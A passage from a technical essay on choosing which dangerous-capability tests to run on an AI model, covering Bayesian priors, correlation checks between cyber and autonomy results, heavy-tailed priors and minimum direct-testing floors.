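where v includes the test's noise. If the prior is right, these surprises average 0, have a variance of 1 and go beyond ±2 about 5% of the time. An average well above 0 means that the forecasts are too low. A variance well above 1 means that they are too confident.

Each result can look ordinary on its own even when the assumed correlation is wrong, so evaluators also need to check the differences between results. For example, a model might score 1.8 above forecast on cyber (1.6 standard deviations) and 0.9 below forecast on autonomy (0.8 standard deviations). Neither result is remarkable alone. But with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the results should have a standard deviation of √(2.5 − 1.6) = 0.95, so the observed difference of 2.7 is 2.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.11, it would be only 1.8.

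This check needs more data than most evaluators have. With ten independent surprises from a correct prior, the measured variance would fall between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of cases. With 40, the range would be 0.61 to 1.48. Surprises from the same model are not independent, so passing the check with only a few models is weak evidence that the prior is correct.

**The evaluator should recompute the choice for every correlation that the first three checks have not ruled out.** If the same test always ranks first, the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter for this round. If the order changes, it helps to compare the losses. In the three-question example, an evaluator who runs the cyber test first loses at most about 0.064 for any r between 0 and 1, provided they interpret the result correctly. Running the autonomy test first can lose up to 0.165. An evaluator with no idea of r therefore has good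 reason to start with the cyber test, even though the autonomy test ranks first over most of the range.

Evaluators should also recalculate their conclusions in the same way. After the disappointing autonomy result, the chance of dangerous cyber capability was 3% or 43%, depending on the assumed correlation. Someone who reports only the 3% figure leaves out the assumption behind it.

### Priors that allow for error

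The evaluator can include uncertainty about correlations in the prior by assigning probabilities to several covariance matrices. If r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.11, the knowledge gradient is 0.517 for the autonomy test and 0.508 for the cyber test. The cyber test ranks first when the probability that r is 0.8 is below about 43%. After the autonomy result that was 2 below forecast, the chance of dangerous cyber capability is 23%, which is too high to justify skipping the cyber test.

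The evaluator can also update the probabilities of the matrices, but here that requires results on two questions, because both matrices give the same forecast for any single test. If cyber is 1.8 above forecast and autonomy 0.9 below, the probability of the higher correlation falls from 50% to about 11%. Averaging the matrices into one is simpler, but then the evaluator can't learn from the results which matrix was better.

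A mixture of priors often requires simulation, and someone has to choose the matrices and their probabilities. If the strong correlation is correct, the extra caution leads to some unnecessary tests. In the example, starting with cyber when r is 0.8 loses 0.049.

A normal prior may also understate the chance that a capability is far above its forecast, and heavier tails raise that chance. The probability of exceeding the forecast by more than three standard deviations is about 0.1% under a normal prior and 0.6% under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. Epoch AI uses t distributions for the prediction intervals on its general index because 13 models are too few to estimate the scatter around the trend precisely.

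With a joint t distribution for the capabilities and test errors, a surprising result also makes the evaluator less certain. The posterior variances from the normal formula change roughly in proportion to

(ν + z²)/(ν + 1)

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. If ν is 5, a result four standard deviations from forecast multiplies them by 3.5, whereas in the normal model the size of the surprise makes no difference.

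Heavier tails make tests of apparently safe capabilities more valuable, so part of the budget goes to those tests. They don't correct an overstated correlation, because the estimates for other questions still move by the same amount. Under the joint t distribution, extreme levels also tend to occur together, even for uncorrelated capabilities. This assumption may be wrong for a model that a developer trained for one skill.

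### Minimum direct testing

A simpler protection is to require a minimum amount of direct testing for every question that involves severe harm, regardless of its knowledge-gradient score. A stricter rule would forbid clearing such a question on spillover alone. Under that rule, an autonomy result could raise concern about cyber capability but could not remove it.

The main argument for floors is that an overstated correlation makes the tests that would reveal the error look not worth running. The evaluator in the example valued a cyber test at 0.002 and had no reason to run it, but a floor would have required it. Direct results also help with later models, because they are the only data from which anyone can estimate correlations between dangerous capabilities. The knowledge gradient leaves out this benefit because it measures a test's value only for the current decision.

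*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives indirect support for testing capabilities directly. It describes an "inability" safety case, which uses the results of dangerous capability evaluations to argue that a system can't cause a certain harm. The paper also assumes that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps. Even if that is right, a single capability could still jump, as cyber may have done in 2026.

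The argument against floors is that they waste budget. If the prior accounts for its own possible errors, the knowledge gradient already gives direct tests their proper value. A floor then either requires a test the evaluator would have run anyway or replaces a better one. With ten severe-harm questions and money for five tests, a floor of one test per question is impossible to meet. Spreading effort thinly can also leave every answer too noisy to change a decision, as in the earlier example with noisy repeats, and a poor direct test may reassure people more than it should.

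Which argument is stronger depends largely on how severe the harm is. Suppose the cyber test costs 0.05, in the same units as the payoffs. After the disappointing autonomy result, the test is worth running if there is more than roughly an 18% chance that the correlation is really 0.11. If the cyber decision matters ten times as much and the test costs the same, that threshold drops to about 1%. Few evaluators could claim to be 99% sure of a correlation between dangerous capabilities in a new kind of model. For minor harms, the floor would often cost more than it is worth.

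In principle, an evaluator could enter that 1% in the prior and use the knowledge gradient to select the test. The floor covers possibilities the evaluator left out or judged too confidently, and it should be small. A cheap, easy test such as HonestCyberEval can meet the floor if the model fails despite trying and having suitable tools.

Refusing to clear any question on spillover alone lowers the expected payoff much more when tests are scarce. In the example, suppose the developer must keep every safeguard on until a direct test supports removing it. With r at 0.8 and one test, the best expected payoff falls from 0.763 to 0.192, because two safeguards stay on regardless of the result. If all three questions are tested directly, the rule does not lower the payoff.

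A less strict rule would allow spillover to clear a question only if the conclusion holds at the lowest correlation the evaluator considers plausible. The autonomy result in the example would fail this condition, because it leaves a 43% chance of dangerous cyber capability when r is 0.11. The strict rule is easier to defend for the most severe harms, because the evaluator may also be wrong about which correlations are plausible.
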